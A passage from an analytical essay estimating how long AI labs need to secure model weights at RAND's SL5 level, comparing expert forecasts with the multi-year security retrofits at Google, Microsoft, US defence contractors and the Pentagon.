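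Her shorter figure, one to two years, was the time she believed was available, not an estimate of how long the work would take. She based it on a forecast that human-level AI might be less than two years away and that far more capable systems could follow soon after. The defences would have to be ready by then. She thought the effort had begun about three years too late, and she still saw no settled answer to the research question of how labs could radically simplify their training systems in one to two years. The first of those years ended in May 2026. Three months later, Anthropic's Risk Report still described every leading lab as unable to defend against the more capable state attacks.

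By March 2026 the Task Force had a technical group of 100 people and had held nine months of workshops. In the draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues aim for SL5 to be available by "2028/2029". Three years from the talk would be May 2028, but the new target could mean as late as December 2029, 19 months later. The Task Force may have moved its deadline or only stated it more loosely.

The date seems to come from the standard's main use case, a lab close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. They don't calculate the date by adding up the time each task would take. They argue that work should start now because a lab must plan buildings and hardware years ahead, but this doesn't establish that the work can be finished in the time available.

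The target is also for having the option of SL5, and activating it could take up to six more months. If the option became available in December 2029 and a lab used it at once, the lab could reach SL5 as late as mid-2030, slightly later than RAND's five years counted from the founding of the Task Force.

In 2025, Nevo proposed a two-to-three-year government effort to protect AI systems from hostile states, with the White House coordinating the Department of Defense, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and others. If American national security suddenly depended on such protection, he wrote, the country would "still be years away" from being able to provide it. Two to three years is the length of the programme he proposed, not a prediction based on a list of tasks.

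Like the Task Force, Nevo wanted government to develop the tools as options, even if labs didn't end up deploying all of them. He wanted a feasibility study first, then small pilot sites that run models but don't train them, and full-scale secure data centres costing tens of billions of dollars only after the pilots had succeeded. He gave no dates for these stages, but because full-scale construction has to wait for the pilots, it may well finish after the two to three years are over.

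Nevo also led the 2024 RAND report that contains the five-year figure. That figure includes putting the measures into operation, while the two to three years in his proposal a year later mostly cover making them available. The shorter estimate therefore doesn't show that he thought the remaining work had halved.

In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, which contradicts the hope that labs could meet Thiergart's shorter deadline. The company has not published a more optimistic figure since it built its prototype. Its doubts deserve weight because its own staff would have to build and use the networks.

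### Running a finished model is a smaller job than training one

In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presented a design for SL5 sites that only do inference, which means running a trained model to get answers from it. It says such sites can be built "today using proven technologies". Two years earlier, RAND had called SL5 "currently not possible".

The claims differ mostly because they cover different things. RAND's 2024 claim covered everything a lab does with a model, including training and research, while an inference site only has to hold a finished model. But there has been progress on inference too. RAND wrote in 2024 that labs needed more research and development before they could serve customers from an SL5 system. In May 2025, Thiergart still considered it an open question whether inference could continue at SL5 at all, and the 2026 design offers an answer.

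"Today" describes the technology, not the schedule. RAND recommends that interested organisations begin detailed design and prototyping, so the first site still has to go through both stages before construction. RAND's summary doesn't estimate how long either will take. The site also wouldn't suit an ordinary commercial service, because it has limited outside connections, fixed software and strict rules about who may enter. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

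An SL5 inference site also wouldn't protect copies of the model stored elsewhere. If a lab keeps the weights on an SL3 research cluster too, the model is only as secure as that cluster. The lab could move a finished model into the site and delete every other copy. Nevo made a similar suggestion, that pilot sites could serve as emergency shelters for models that turn out to be dangerous after training. But moving the model wouldn't help if a spy had already copied the weights during training.

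For training and research, nobody has made a claim comparable to RAND's. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a lab following their rules could still spread a training run over several sites. A lab that wants to keep developing its most valuable models at SL5 therefore cannot assume that RAND's "today" applies to that work.

### What RAND's interviews can support

RAND's figures carry authority because it interviewed experts. RAND puts the number at 32 in its methods chapter and 31 in its conclusion, while Rodriguez and Harris say about 30. The difference hardly matters, because RAND did not calculate its time estimates from how many experts agreed with them.

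The 32 consisted of:

| Group | Experts |
|---|---|
| Information security staff at leading AI companies | 8 |
| Other senior staff at leading AI companies | 6 |
| Government national security staff specialising in information security | 6 |
| Information security experts from industry | 6 |
| Independent AI experts who had worked at leading labs | 4 |
| Specialists in insider threats | 2 |

Eighteen of the 32 experts worked or had worked at a leading lab. They knew best what security measures a lab's systems could handle, but they also had a stake in how demanding the recommendations were. The six government experts were the most likely to know how long it takes to protect a system against foreign spies.

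To estimate how likely each attack was to succeed, RAND first had experts score the attacks on a five-point scale. It then showed them draft scores and asked for corrections, and finally brought experts together in workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to start with the scores they thought were wrong. It ignored claims that the evidence contradicted, such as the claim that a group could not carry out an attack it had already carried out several times.

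RAND describes no similar procedure for estimating how long the work takes. Its four steps were to define the attackers, list their methods, score those methods and assign protective measures to levels. It did not ask the experts to estimate how many months each measure would take and then compare their answers. The interviews therefore support RAND's account of what a lab has to build much better than they support the figures "about a year" and "five years". Both figures are the judgement of well-informed people, and nobody outside RAND can tell how many of the experts would have given the same number.

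The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but they disputed the basic requirements for SL4 and SL5, especially measures that would reduce productivity, collaboration or a lab's openness. Some insisted that a lab could not secure its weights unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unrealistic. These disputes affect the schedule because the contested measures are often the ones that force a lab to rebuild its research tools.

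### How independent are the estimates?

The estimates of three years, two to three years and five years roughly agree, but they aren't fully independent, because many of the same people produced them.

Nevo led the 2024 report and wrote the 2025 proposal. His co-author Dan Lahav ran the security company Pattern Labs when the report came out, and Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* now names him as Irregular's chief executive. Thiergart and colleagues thank two other senior people at Irregular for contributing to the SL5 standard. Ladish said that talking to RAND's authors, especially Lahav and Nevo, had influenced his thinking a lot.

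The two groups also shared three advisers. RAND thanks 18 experts by name, Thiergart and colleagues thank 19, and both lists include Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Vijay Bolina, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud. Clinton is deputy security chief at Anthropic, which is sceptical about isolated networks.

The estimates also use the same terms. The SL5 Task Force took its goal from RAND's scale, and RAND's 2026 design uses the same level. If RAND set the threshold for SL5 in the wrong place, every estimate based on it has the same error.

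The figures may still be right, but their agreement adds little confidence beyond what one well-informed group could provide. Few people know both how AI labs work and how states attack computer systems, so those who do are bound to know each other.

Most of the people who made these estimates also want others to act soon. That gives them a reason to favor an estimate long enough to justify starting now but short enough to make success seem possible, and two to five years is both. RAND's 2026 researchers had a similar reason to stress that their design is ready. Anthropic's doubts about isolated networks don't fit this pattern, though a lab may have its own reasons to call an expensive measure impractical.

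### Whether there is a finish line

Some of RAND's experts would have rejected the question of how long SL5 takes. Some said that a lab with SL3 protections would be secure against all attackers, including the most capable states. If they are right, a lab can stop at SL3, and Anthropic's 20 months are a fair first guess for most of the time it needs. Others claimed that no system could ever be a significant hurdle for a top-priority operation, in which case no amount of time would be enough.

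RAND doesn't report the reasons for these views or how many experts held them. The optimists have to account for the eight attack methods that RAND considered feasible for states but not for lesser attackers, since a lab at SL3 has not specifically defended itself against them. They could reply that a state will abandon a difficult target for an easier one. Ladish thought that advanced states could break into almost any target but had to choose carefully, because a zero-day costs millions of dollars and may become useless once someone notices it. This argument works for an unimportant target but is much weaker for a lab whose model a government badly wants.

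Past breaches support the pessimists. The United States had spent more than $50 billion on the F-35 fighter's intellectual property alone, but Ladish describes how Chinese hackers stole designs of the plane by getting into less secure companies that worked on the project. Chinese state hackers also took 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including answers from security clearance forms. These cases show that importance and money do not guarantee protection, but nobody has rated the victims on RAND's scale, so they don't show that SL5 would have failed.

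A lab may also wrongly believe it has finished. Nevo told Rodriguez that there is no good way to establish from first principles that a system is secure, and that the field advances mainly by finding new weaknesses and fixing them. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, a Russian espionage group hid a backdoor in the updates of a widely used software product. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the attackers chose more than 200 of them to exploit. The attackers went undetected for roughly 14 months. A lab breached in this way could declare itself secure and discover the breach more than a year later. RAND adds that its own assessments probably underestimate the threat, partly because most top-level state operations never become public. If so, the work will take longer than RAND expects.

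A lab can also follow every rule in a written standard and still lose its weights by a route the rules don't cover. RAND partly accepts this objection, calling its lists of measures a rough guide, not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Weights are harder to protect than a document in a safe, because the lab has to use them every day.

It is more useful to define the finish line by odds than to demand perfect security. A lab could aim, for instance, for an 80 to 90 per cent chance that a top-priority Chinese operation would fail to steal its weights within two years. This is roughly what SL5 means in practice, though RAND attaches no probability to it. If $q$ is the chance of holding out for two years and the risk stays constant, the chance of holding out for $t$ years is

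$$P(t) = q^{t/2}$$

A lab that met this goal would have reached a sensible definition of SL5, but it would have only a 57 to 77 per cent chance of keeping its weights for five years. This assumes a constant risk, which is a simplification because both attackers and defenders will improve.

The experts who doubt SL5 are therefore right that there is no date after which a lab is out of danger. But the work is still useful, because making attacks harder causes some to fail and discourages others. A lab can at best use the published estimates to predict when its protective measures will be in place.

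### The estimates side by side

| Date | Source | Time given | What it covers | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* | As long as five years | Some of the research and development for SL5 | RAND's figure, which Ladish could not judge |
| May 2024 | RAND | About a year | Most of eight first priorities, mainly SL3 measures | Expert judgement, if the lab gives them priority |
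| May 2024 | RAND | "e.g., five years" | Developing and deploying measures against the most capable states | Expert judgement, offered as an example |
| May 2025 | *Security* | Three years, though needed in one to two | The option to deploy SL5 | A target, and a forecast of AI progress |
| 2025 | Nevo | Two to three years | A government effort to create the option of SL5 | The proposed length of a programme |
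| March 2026 | Thiergart and colleagues | By 2028/2029, then up to six months | The option of SL5, including for training, and its activation | A target that matches forecasts of automated AI research |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Probably more than one to two years | Isolated networks for research | Early internal discussions |
| August 2026 | RAND | Possible "today" | SL5 sites that only run finished models | A design that uses proven technology, with no construction time |

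## How long have large companies taken to harden systems already in use?

Google and Microsoft have each rebuilt the defences of very large systems while people kept using them, in both cases after hackers linked to China had broken in. Their timelines can be compared with the forecasts for AI labs.

| | Google's BeyondCorp | Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that came before | Operation Aurora, disclosed January 2010 | Theft of government emails, found June 2023 |
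| Start | About 2011 | November 2023 |
| Early measured result | Over half of all devices moved within a year, published in 2017 | About 94 per cent of credentials confined to their own systems, April 2025 |
| Bulk of the work done | Between 2017 and 2020 | Not by July 2026 |
| Left over | Some staff still on the old kind of remote access in June 2023 | All but three objectives short of their target in July 2026 |

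Except for one official review of Microsoft, these facts come from the two companies themselves. Both sell security products, so they have a reason to describe their progress generously.

### Google moves its staff off the trusted network

Operation Aurora was a hacking campaign against more than two dozen companies. The hackers took intellectual property from Google and got into selected Gmail accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, reported in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the hackers also wanted to know where companies kept the source code for logins, which engineers wrote it and how companies managed the cryptographic keys.

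Like most companies, Google then trusted its own office network. A computer on that network could reach internal services directly, and staff elsewhere connected to it through a VPN, software that treats a remote computer as if it were in the office. Google (2019) wrote that by 2011 it had recognised this as a problem. Its reasons to change included spying and the growing number of employees working outside the office.

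BeyondCorp, the programme that replaced this arrangement, is a form of zero trust in which a gateway in front of each service checks the user, the device and the device's condition. In December 2014, nearly five years after the disclosure, *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014), the first paper on the programme, still described the change as under way: "We are removing the requirement for a privileged intranet."

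Google could not check devices until it knew which ones it had. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes an inventory built from more than 15 data sources, many of which identified the same machine differently. The asset register might hold a laptop's serial number, the disk-encryption system its hard drive's number, and the network equipment its network card's address. Nobody could tell that the three records described one laptop until software on it reported all the numbers together. Repairs made records harder to match because technicians moved parts between machines. If two devices ended up in one record, someone might have to inspect them in person to separate them.

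Google audited its whole fleet of devices before it introduced BeyondCorp, because an error in the inventory could lock an employee out of his work (Google, 2019). It also redefined job classifications to establish who needed source code, bug reports or customer records, as Max Saltonstall of Google describes in eWeek's *Google Outlines Best Practices for Zero-Trust Data Access Controls*.

Google had to keep its old network working during the migration. It considered blocking access to one application after another but judged this hard to coordinate and risky for people's work. *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) explains that Google instead built a second network with the final restrictions already in place and moved computers to it when they were ready. To find out which were ready, it installed a simulator on employees' computers that recorded every connection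 the new network would have blocked but still let it through. Google automatically moved computers with a clean record. Osborn and colleagues report that Google also used this kind of analysis to find services it thought it had shut down.

Google spent most of the time on groundwork. It took years to install the layer that checks a device's certificate before admitting it to the network, and several more before it could use the inventory to assign devices to networks. Google moved more than half of its devices within a year, but only after this groundwork was done, its web applications were behind the gateway, and the automatic process was running. It also had the unusual advantage that most of its heavily used applications already ran in a web browser.

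By mid-2017 Google was moving whole sites to the new network by default and granting exceptions to people whose work required them. When its offices closed in 2020, only the exceptions remained. Google therefore finished most of the move between those dates, six to nine years after it recognised the problem.

### The applications that would not move

Some programs did not fit the new design. Computer-aided design tools expected to open files on a shared server, and some third-party products could not present a certificate or accepted connections only from a fixed list of addresses. A few programs had worked only by accident, because the old network allowed nearly all traffic. Google could not review every request by hand, so it let full-time employees grant themselves exceptions from a list of known problem cases. It also permitted printer traffic, direct connections between machines and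 an emergency chat system on the new network.

*BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (Gonçalves, O'Malley and Saltonstall, 2023) describes what happened at Google after the main move succeeded. Management lost interest, and the remaining work was underfunded. Google switched off the data analysis that had shown which workflows people depended on. The number of people with exceptions grew, in groups of dozens to thousands, and the BeyondCorp team understood their needs less and less.

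The pandemic helped restart the work. The privileged network existed only inside the offices, so staff working from home could not reach it. During 2020 and 2021 many teams switched to the company VPN, and Google then withdrew their exceptions. This was a compromise because a VPN still trusts a computer based on its connection, but each permitted flow of data now had a known owner. In June 2023, 13 years and five months after the Aurora disclosure, Google was still moving the remaining VPN users to something better. Gonçalves and colleagues report that the "last 20%" of the migration took disproportionate effort.

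In Dark Reading's *9 Years After*, a writer whose company had taken a path parallel to Google's reports that the company was "still not done changing" nine years after Aurora.

### Microsoft and the key it did not retire

Microsoft made security a company-wide priority in January 2002, eight years before Google disclosed Aurora. Bill Gates, its co-founder and then chairman, told all employees that when they had to choose between adding features and resolving security issues, "we need to choose security". This began the Trustworthy Computing initiative. According to Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, Microsoft had to halt development of its core software for the initiative.

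Trustworthy Computing gives no duration to compare, because Gates asked employees to keep improving security permanently, "as threats evolve". Twenty-two years later, however, the Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos" and that its security culture needed an overhaul.

The Board's main evidence was the history of a single cryptographic key, which Microsoft created in 2016 to sign the digital passes that admit people to consumer email accounts. Microsoft meant to retire the key in March 2021. The key belonged to a system more than 20 years old, in which staff replaced keys by hand. Microsoft had automated key replacement in its newer system for business customers and planned to do the same for consumers. Before it did, a manual replacement led to a major cloud outage in 2021, and Microsoft stopped replacing the consumer keys altogether. It had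 no alarm to warn staff about the age of active keys.

In May 2023 a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used the 2016 key to forge passes. The forged passes also worked on business accounts because of a separate flaw, which arose when Microsoft built a common service for both systems. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Google has linked the hackers behind Aurora to at least one entity tied to this group.

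The Board found that the key the state attackers used to get in would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had finished moving the consumer system to automatic key replacement.

Between 24 June and 3 July 2023, Microsoft revoked the key, repaired the flaw and replaced other signing keys with new ones from the safer business system, finishing in ten days some of the work it had put off for two years. A company can evidently fix a leftover weakness very quickly once it knows exactly which one matters, but replacing keys is a much smaller job than rebuilding the system that issues them.

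### The Secure Future Initiative in percentages

Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative on 2 November 2023, less than five months after the State Department alerted it to the intrusion. The programme covers logins, keys, networks, engineering tools, the separation of internal systems, and attack detection and response. In March 2024 the Board recommended that Microsoft publish a plan with specific timelines and suggested that it hold back new features until it had substantially improved its security.

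Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the work on its Secure Future Initiative by April 2025 at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months, or about 31,000 years of labour. Thurrott rejects Microsoft's description of the initiative as the largest security engineering effort in history, because the company did not stop developing its core products this time.

Even so, Microsoft has finished few of the SFI's objectives. The *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) listed 28 objectives, of which five were nearing completion and 12 showed significant progress. In the *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three had reached their target state, three were nearing completion and 12 again showed significant progress. If there were still 28 objectives, the number finished or nearly finished had risen from five to six in eight months.

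Progress differs widely from one task to another. Microsoft gave these figures for November 2025, two years into the programme:

| Task | Share done |
|---|---|
| Logins that resist phishing, across users and devices | 99.6% |
| Production infrastructure in a central inventory | Over 98% |
| Credentials that cannot open a different internal system | About 98% |
| Machines that sign business logins moved to confidential computing | About 95% |
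| Business login passes checked with standard code | Over 94% |
| Programme to cut excessive access rights | 78% |
| Services that keep security logs in the standard format | Over 72% |

Logging comes last in this list, although Microsoft had lacked the logs in 2023 to determine how or when Storm-0558 stole the key, according to the Board.

The percentages are not directly comparable, because what they count can differ. In November 2025 Microsoft described its work to cut software build systems off from public package sources as about 89 per cent complete. Eight months later, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reported that its defaults kept 83 per cent of build pipelines away from unapproved sources. The company probably changed what it was counting, since it is unlikely to have removed the protection. An earlier figure of 92 per cent for phishing-resistant logins, quoted by Practical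 365, covered only "employee productivity accounts".

Microsoft has also added work to its programme since it began in 2023. Encryption that could withstand a future quantum computer was in early planning in November 2025. By July 2026 it had become a measured engineering requirement, with a goal of 2029 for critical products and services. The programme now has at least one target more than five years after its start, and Microsoft has said that the objectives may shift.

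### Why the last part takes longest

A company that hardens systems already in use has to find them first, and keep looking as new ones arrive. Before Microsoft could retire 1.4 million unused applications, it had to find them and recognise that they were unused. In April 2020 it completed its purchase of Affirmed Networks, a maker of mobile network technology. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised the device of an Affirmed engineer, and it then gave that engineer a corporate login. The group was inside Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. Even a perfect inventory from March 2020 would have missed that device. Microsoft now registers about 80 per cent of its software assets when someone creates them and the rest within 24 hours, so its inventory stays nearly current.

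Engineers then have to replace a system without interrupting it, so they deploy the new control twice, first in a mode that only observes and then, after correcting whatever it would have broken, in a mode that enforces. Google did this for laptops with its simulator. In November 2025 Microsoft had about 1.1 million cloud resources inside its new network boundary in learning mode, but only about 500,000 in enforced mode. A company that skips the observation risks an outage, and the 2021 outage shows that such an accident can stop a security measure for years.

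The remainder shrinks more slowly than the total suggests. Suppose that a team clears the same fraction $c$ of whatever is left each month. The share still to do after $t$ months is

$$R(t) = (1-c)^t$$

On this assumption, going from 50 to 99 per cent takes 5.6 times as long as reaching 50 per cent. A company that converted half its devices in one year would need more than six and a half years in total to reach 99 per cent.

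Microsoft's progress in confining credentials to their own systems has been worse than this model predicts. The share completed rose from about 94 per cent in April 2025 to about 98 per cent in November and 98.7 per cent in July 2026. Microsoft therefore cleared roughly 15 per cent of what was left each month until November, but only about 5 per cent a month after that. At the slower pace, it would need about four more years to reach 99.9 per cent. The earlier figures are rounded, but the slowdown remains whichever way Microsoft rounded them. The total may also have grown.

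Microsoft made faster progress on phishing-resistant logins, cutting the unprotected share by more than nine-tenths, from 0.4 per cent to 0.03 per cent, over the same eight months. This is probably because one solution suits almost every person and device, whereas each remaining credential may belong to a different application that somebody has to change. The last stage of a retrofit is slow when the remaining cases have little in common. Google's were just as varied, and its engineers needed separate solutions for printers, remote connections, the emergency chat system and programs that could not use the web gateway.

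Divided ownership causes as much delay as engineering. The leftover cases at Google belonged to so many parts of the company that no single executive could order them finished. In 2016 Osborn and colleagues wrote that every exception for a service had an owner and an expiry date that software enforced. Seven years later, Gonçalves and colleagues described exceptions that had lasted much longer than planned and were hard to assign to an executive. The earlier rule may have covered only some kinds of exception, or it may have lapsed when the programme lost support. The programme lost its funding when each remaining case needed more attention than earlier ones.

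Google eventually cleared most of the rest by assigning a dedicated team of security engineers, support staff and programme managers. The team set deadlines months ahead and let users opt out for a limited time if they explained which task had failed. The team learned from the opt-outs which cases it still didn't understand. Gonçalves and colleagues conclude that waiting for teams to update their own systems does not work.

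### Finishing a programme and withstanding a state

On 19 January 2024, eleven weeks after announcing its initiative, Microsoft disclosed that a group the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service had got into highly sensitive corporate email accounts. In March it added that the group had also reached source code and internal systems. The Board was troubled that the intrusion came only months after the Chinese theft. Eleven weeks is too short for a programme of this size to have changed much, so the intrusion is poor evidence that the measures don't work, but it does show the risk a company runs during the years it takes to install them.

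Microsoft's percentages also measure how widely its controls are in place, not how often capable attackers failed. Attackers look for whatever the programme has missed, and Storm-0558 needed only one key. At 99.97 per cent coverage, 30 of every 100,000 combinations of user and device still lack a phishing-resistant login.

Microsoft also cannot be sure that it has closed the route the thieves took. It drew up 46 hypotheses about how the key was stolen, including an insider and a quantum computer that could break its encryption, and nine months after the discovery it had confirmed none of them. The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion, using a custom alert built on a log that Microsoft then supplied only with a premium licence.

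The Board cited Google's login system as a better design. Google records most passes in a database when it issues them, so that it can recognise a forged one, and replaces keys automatically where possible. This description came from Google's briefing to the Board, not from a test. The Board's broader finding is better supported. Each practice it recommended is already in use at one or more major cloud providers, so Microsoft did not have to wait for any of them to be invented.

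Nobody has shown publicly that Google would now stop a standard operation by a leading state group, let alone a top-priority one. BeyondCorp checks the user and the device, so it does little against a disloyal employee with legitimate access, such as the engineer who took Google's chip-design documents. Zero trust is also only one of the measures RAND expects on the way to SL4, so a company could complete BeyondCorp and still lack SL4's hardware limits on outgoing data.

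## How long have governments and their contractors taken to meet the same standards?

Google and Microsoft worked towards their own targets, so their records don't show how long any particular RAND level takes. The US government's record comes closer, because RAND wrote several government standards into its levels. At SL3, a lab should follow NIST SP 800-171, 110 requirements for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information, and in future also Level 3 of the Pentagon's certification scheme for contractors. At SL4, it should comply with FedRAMP High, the strictest rules for commercial cloud services holding unclassified federal data, and reach "Optimal", the top grade of CISA's zero-trust model. At SL5, its protection should be equivalent to that of Top Secret/SCI material, which is intelligence that only specially cleared people may handle.

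Each standard is a small part of what its security level requires. SP 800-171, for example, is one of about 40 entries in RAND's SL3 benchmark, which also includes decoy systems and restricted interfaces to the weights. The time an organisation takes to meet a standard is therefore the minimum time it needs to reach the level.

### Defence contractors and the deadline of 2017

The US Department of Defense (renamed the Department of War by the Trump administration) relies on about 200,000 private companies. Many of them hold controlled unclassified information, such as engineering drawings, which is not secret but the government doesn't want published. According to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, these companies have had to apply the 110 requirements since 2016. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, by the think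 tank CSIS, gives 2017. The rule came first, and contractors then had until the end of 2017 to comply.

Most of the requirements are ordinary precautions such as staff training, two-factor logins and risk monitoring, but contractors missed the deadline by a wide margin. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently protect the information. Assessors who examined a group of contractors that year found that they met 39 per cent of the requirements on average and that none met them all, although these companies knew the rule and wanted to comply. In 2022, more than four years after the deadline, the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation. A company is in violation if it misses a single requirement, so that result doesn't show how far the ten still had to go.

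According to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the Department of Defense relied on bidders' own statements that they met the standard and verified them only "in some instances". CSIS puts the period of self-reporting at eight years.

The department announced a certification scheme, the CMMC, in 2019. Its main purpose was to check whether contractors were meeting their existing requirements, and it added few new ones. Level 1 covers 15 basic requirements, and Level 2 covers the 110 requirements. Level 3 adds 24 more for companies whose information is likely to attract advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and patient hacking groups that often work for states.

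Checking compliance required a separate, long programme. Companies complained about its cost and complexity, and in November 2021 the department announced a simpler version. It finalised the rule in October 2024 and began putting it into contracts on 10 November 2025, six years after the first announcement. At first, contractors could still assess themselves. Outside assessors were to check most contractors holding defence-related information from November 2026, and government assessors were to begin Level 3 reviews in November 2027. The scheme was to cover all relevant contracts in November 2028, almost eleven years after the original deadline.

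On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended the outside assessments, four months before they were due to start. Under a memo of 3 September, contracting officers had to remove them from existing contracts as well as open tenders (MeriTalk, *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*). In late October a task force set out short- and medium-term steps for the programme (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026). The pause was still in force on 18 November, when small contractors testified about it to a House subcommittee (covered in MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*).

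Nearly nine years after the deadline, the government still doesn't know how many contractors comply. Contractors' scores for themselves have reached a record high, but their confidence in those scores fell by 24 percentage points in a survey covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*. CyberSheath, which ran the survey, sells compliance services and gains from such doubts. Another survey, covered by MeriTalk, found that only 63 per cent of contractors that had undergone an outside assessment passed at the first attempt, even though they were the best prepared. Most had come forward before they were required to, and 97 per cent had used outside help.

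Nobody has a useful figure for how long it takes to meet Level 3, the part of the scheme meant to protect against state hackers, because the reviews planned for 2027 are on hold. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes Level 3, although routine checks against it have never begun.

### What held the contractors up

Technical obstacles account for very little of the contractors' nine years. About three-quarters of the contractors are small businesses, and money was a serious constraint. The Pentagon estimated that a small company's first outside assessment at Level 2 would cost about $102,000, assuming that the protections were already in place. The Small Business Administration, the federal agency that represents small firms, put the total at up to $594,000, including new systems and fixes. Most of the difference is the cost of work that companies should have finished by the end of 2017. The Small Business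 Administration had campaigned against the scheme, so its figure may be high, but the owner of a five-person company also told the House subcommittee that he had been quoted just under $200,000.

Contractors also struggled to work out what they had to protect. Officials and large contractors often mark whole packages of data as sensitive when only a small part is, and a supplier then has to secure every system that handles the package. Some large contractors demand Level 2 from suppliers that don't hold any sensitive information, in case they receive some later. The department's task force concluded that clearer marking would do the most to reduce the number of companies that have to pay for Level 2. But Allison Giddens, co-owner of a precision manufacturer in Georgia, testified that engineers can't cut the sensitive details out of a drawing without removing what a supplier needs to make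 the part.

Outside assessors were scarce too. By December 2025 the scheme had 92 approved assessment firms and 633 certified assessors, of whom 290 could lead an assessment. ExecutiveGov puts the number of contractors needing Level 2 certification at about 80,000. Since a certificate lasts three years, each lead assessor would have had to complete about

$$\frac{80{,}000}{290 \times 3} \approx 92$$

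assessments a year, or nearly two a week. GAO found that the department had not worked out what it would do if there were too few assessors. The number would have grown over the 36-month introduction, but it would have had to grow a great deal.

An AI lab shares few of these problems. It can afford the bill, it knows which files hold the weights, and it needs no certificate. The scheme's deadline for closing gaps may be a better guide to how long the engineering takes. A contractor that falls short on a limited set of Level 2 requirements can receive a conditional status, but it has to close the gaps within 180 days. Officials evidently think that an organisation that already meets most of SP 800-171 can finish the rest in six months.

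### The Pentagon's own move to zero trust

The department also set itself a deadline for zero trust. Its November 2022 strategy required all its components, from the armed services to small agencies, to reach a "target level" by 30 September 2027, the end of fiscal year 2027. This level consists of 91 activities, according to the Department of the Air Force's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive*. They include dividing networks into small zones and managing every user's identity in one system.

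Breaking Defense's *Pentagon 14% of the way to zero trust compliance* (February 2025) reported that the department was 14 per cent of the way to compliance, with identity management and data labelling among the main difficulties. An average component would have finished about 13 of the 91 activities in 27 months, and would have to work more than five times as fast to finish the other 78 in the remaining 31 months. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the 14 per cent counts only completed activities. A component gets no credit for equipment it has bought and half installed, and many activities may end close together near the deadline. Google's move also sped up only after its engineers had finished the groundwork.

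There are other reasons to doubt the date. In June 2025, GAO (2025) reviewed 24 of the department's IT business programmes, which handle work such as pay and logistics. Four had no plan to reach zero trust by 2027, little more than two years away. Officials were still working to the same deadline in February 2026, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *War Department Advances Zero Trust to Meet 2027 Federal Mandate*.

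Meeting the deadline would still leave the department short of what RAND asks for at SL4. The Pentagon has its own two levels, target and advanced. "Advanced" is the closest to CISA's "Optimal", though the two scales don't convert exactly. A slide in *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (Resnick, 2025), from the Pentagon's zero-trust office, puts the advanced level for ordinary unclassified and Secret systems in fiscal 2032, almost ten years after the strategy. For operational technology, the computers that run machinery and buildings, it gives provisional dates of 2030 for the target level and 2033 for the advanced level.

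The civilian agencies had less time to meet a lower standard. In January 2022, the White House gave them until the end of September 2024 to meet a first set of zero-trust goals, such as phishing-resistant logins.

### FedRAMP High

FedRAMP is the programme through which US agencies approve commercial cloud services. Its "High" baseline, for data whose loss could do severe harm, such as police and hospital records, has more than 400 controls, compared with the 110 requirements of SP 800-171. Cloud companies commonly allow a year to eighteen months for an authorisation. That time covers documentation, an outside assessment, repairs and the agency's decision. A company that must first build or rebuild its service needs longer.

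The figure could be too high for an AI lab, which needs only the controls and can skip the wait for an agency's signature, or too low, because a lab seldom starts with a product designed for government customers. Amazon and Microsoft received High authorisations for their government clouds as soon as the baseline came out in June 2016, because they had taken part in the pilot. A lab that rents from them gets the guards, locks and much of the network security already in place. This helps less at SL4, where RAND doubts that any standard cloud service could host the weights.

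### Building new instead of repairing

The government has moved faster when it built from scratch. In early 2013 the CIA chose Amazon to build an isolated cloud for the US intelligence agencies, under a contract reportedly worth $600 million. IBM, a losing bidder, challenged the award, and a court ruled in Amazon's favour that October. The cloud opened in the summer of 2014, about a year and a half after the award and less than a year after the ruling. Microsoft announced a Top Secret version of its own cloud in December 2020 and opened it in August 2021, but construction had begun before the announcement, so the project took more than eight months.

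These sites handle material at the classification level that RAND uses as its benchmark for SL5. Amazon could build one quickly because it was copying a service it already ran elsewhere onto machines that nobody depended on yet. It also had a customer that knew the security rules, could approve the result and wanted it badly. An AI lab building its first isolated site would have to design part of it from scratch and find someone else to do what that customer did.

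The opening date of a new cloud also doesn't show when its customers moved in, because each agency still had to transfer its data and adapt its programs. In doing so, agencies faced the same problems as any other organisation with old systems. A lab would have to move its research in the same way. The comparison fits best for a site that only runs finished models, because it has little to move.

Some contractors now want to use this route to avoid retrofitting their own systems. At the November hearing, two of the witnesses proposed secure online environments where suppliers could work with sensitive information without building protected systems themselves. Giddens thought this would help but noted that machinists would still need printed drawings on the shop floor.

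### The cases together

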